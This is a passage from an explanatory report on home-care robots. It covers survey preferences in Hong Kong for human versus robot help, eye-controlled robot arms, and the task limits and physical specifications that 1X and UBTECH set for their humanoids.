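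Preferences in Hong Kong fit this reasoning. People who could manage daily activities independently strongly preferred a human to help them bathe, with an average score of 1.86. Partially dependent people averaged 3.37 and dependent people 3.56, which means both groups leaned towards a robot. Lee and colleagues suspect that many of them don't have enough human help. If so, their higher scores may reflect a shortage of carers more than a liking for robots. All three groups still wanted a human to help with eating and with deciding on medication.

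The effects of having no help can build up slowly. Some of the people Ajaykumar and Huang visited lived with more dust because they couldn't clean, and others had moved to a home with less space to look after. A robot that dusted badly might still be better than no help, if it didn't knock things over.

For some disabled people, using a robot can be a way to do a task themselves. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) covers robot arms that people control with their eyes, and most of its small group of participants strongly preferred to manage eating independently. Someone who can't lift a fork might reject a robot that feeds them on its own schedule but welcome one that moves when they choose.

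### Limits that manufacturers set

1X gives owners little guidance on which tasks to decline. In the launch announcement, Jang and colleagues offer a remote Expert for unfamiliar chores but don't name any that NEO must never attempt. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (July 2026) claimed that NEO could perform "virtually any task a human can do with their hands". This claim is about the hardware, since 1X also called data the remaining barrier.

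The clearest limits on 1X's order page are physical. Each arm can hold 18 pounds (about 8 kg), so a pot containing 10 litres of water would be too heavy for one arm. The hands are submersible, but the body is only splash-proof. The robot can lift 154 pounds (70 kg), which is more than many adults weigh. The specifications don't mention lifting people, but an owner caring for a frail parent could easily assume from that figure that the robot is allowed to lift the parent.

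The Chinese manufacturer UBTECH sets much stricter limits in the manual for a humanoid it sells for research and education. Users must be at least 18 and must not use the robot for other purposes. People with limited sensory or cognitive abilities may use it only with help from trained staff. Such a rule makes sense for a laboratory machine, but on a home robot it would exclude some of the people who have the most to lose by declining a robot's help.
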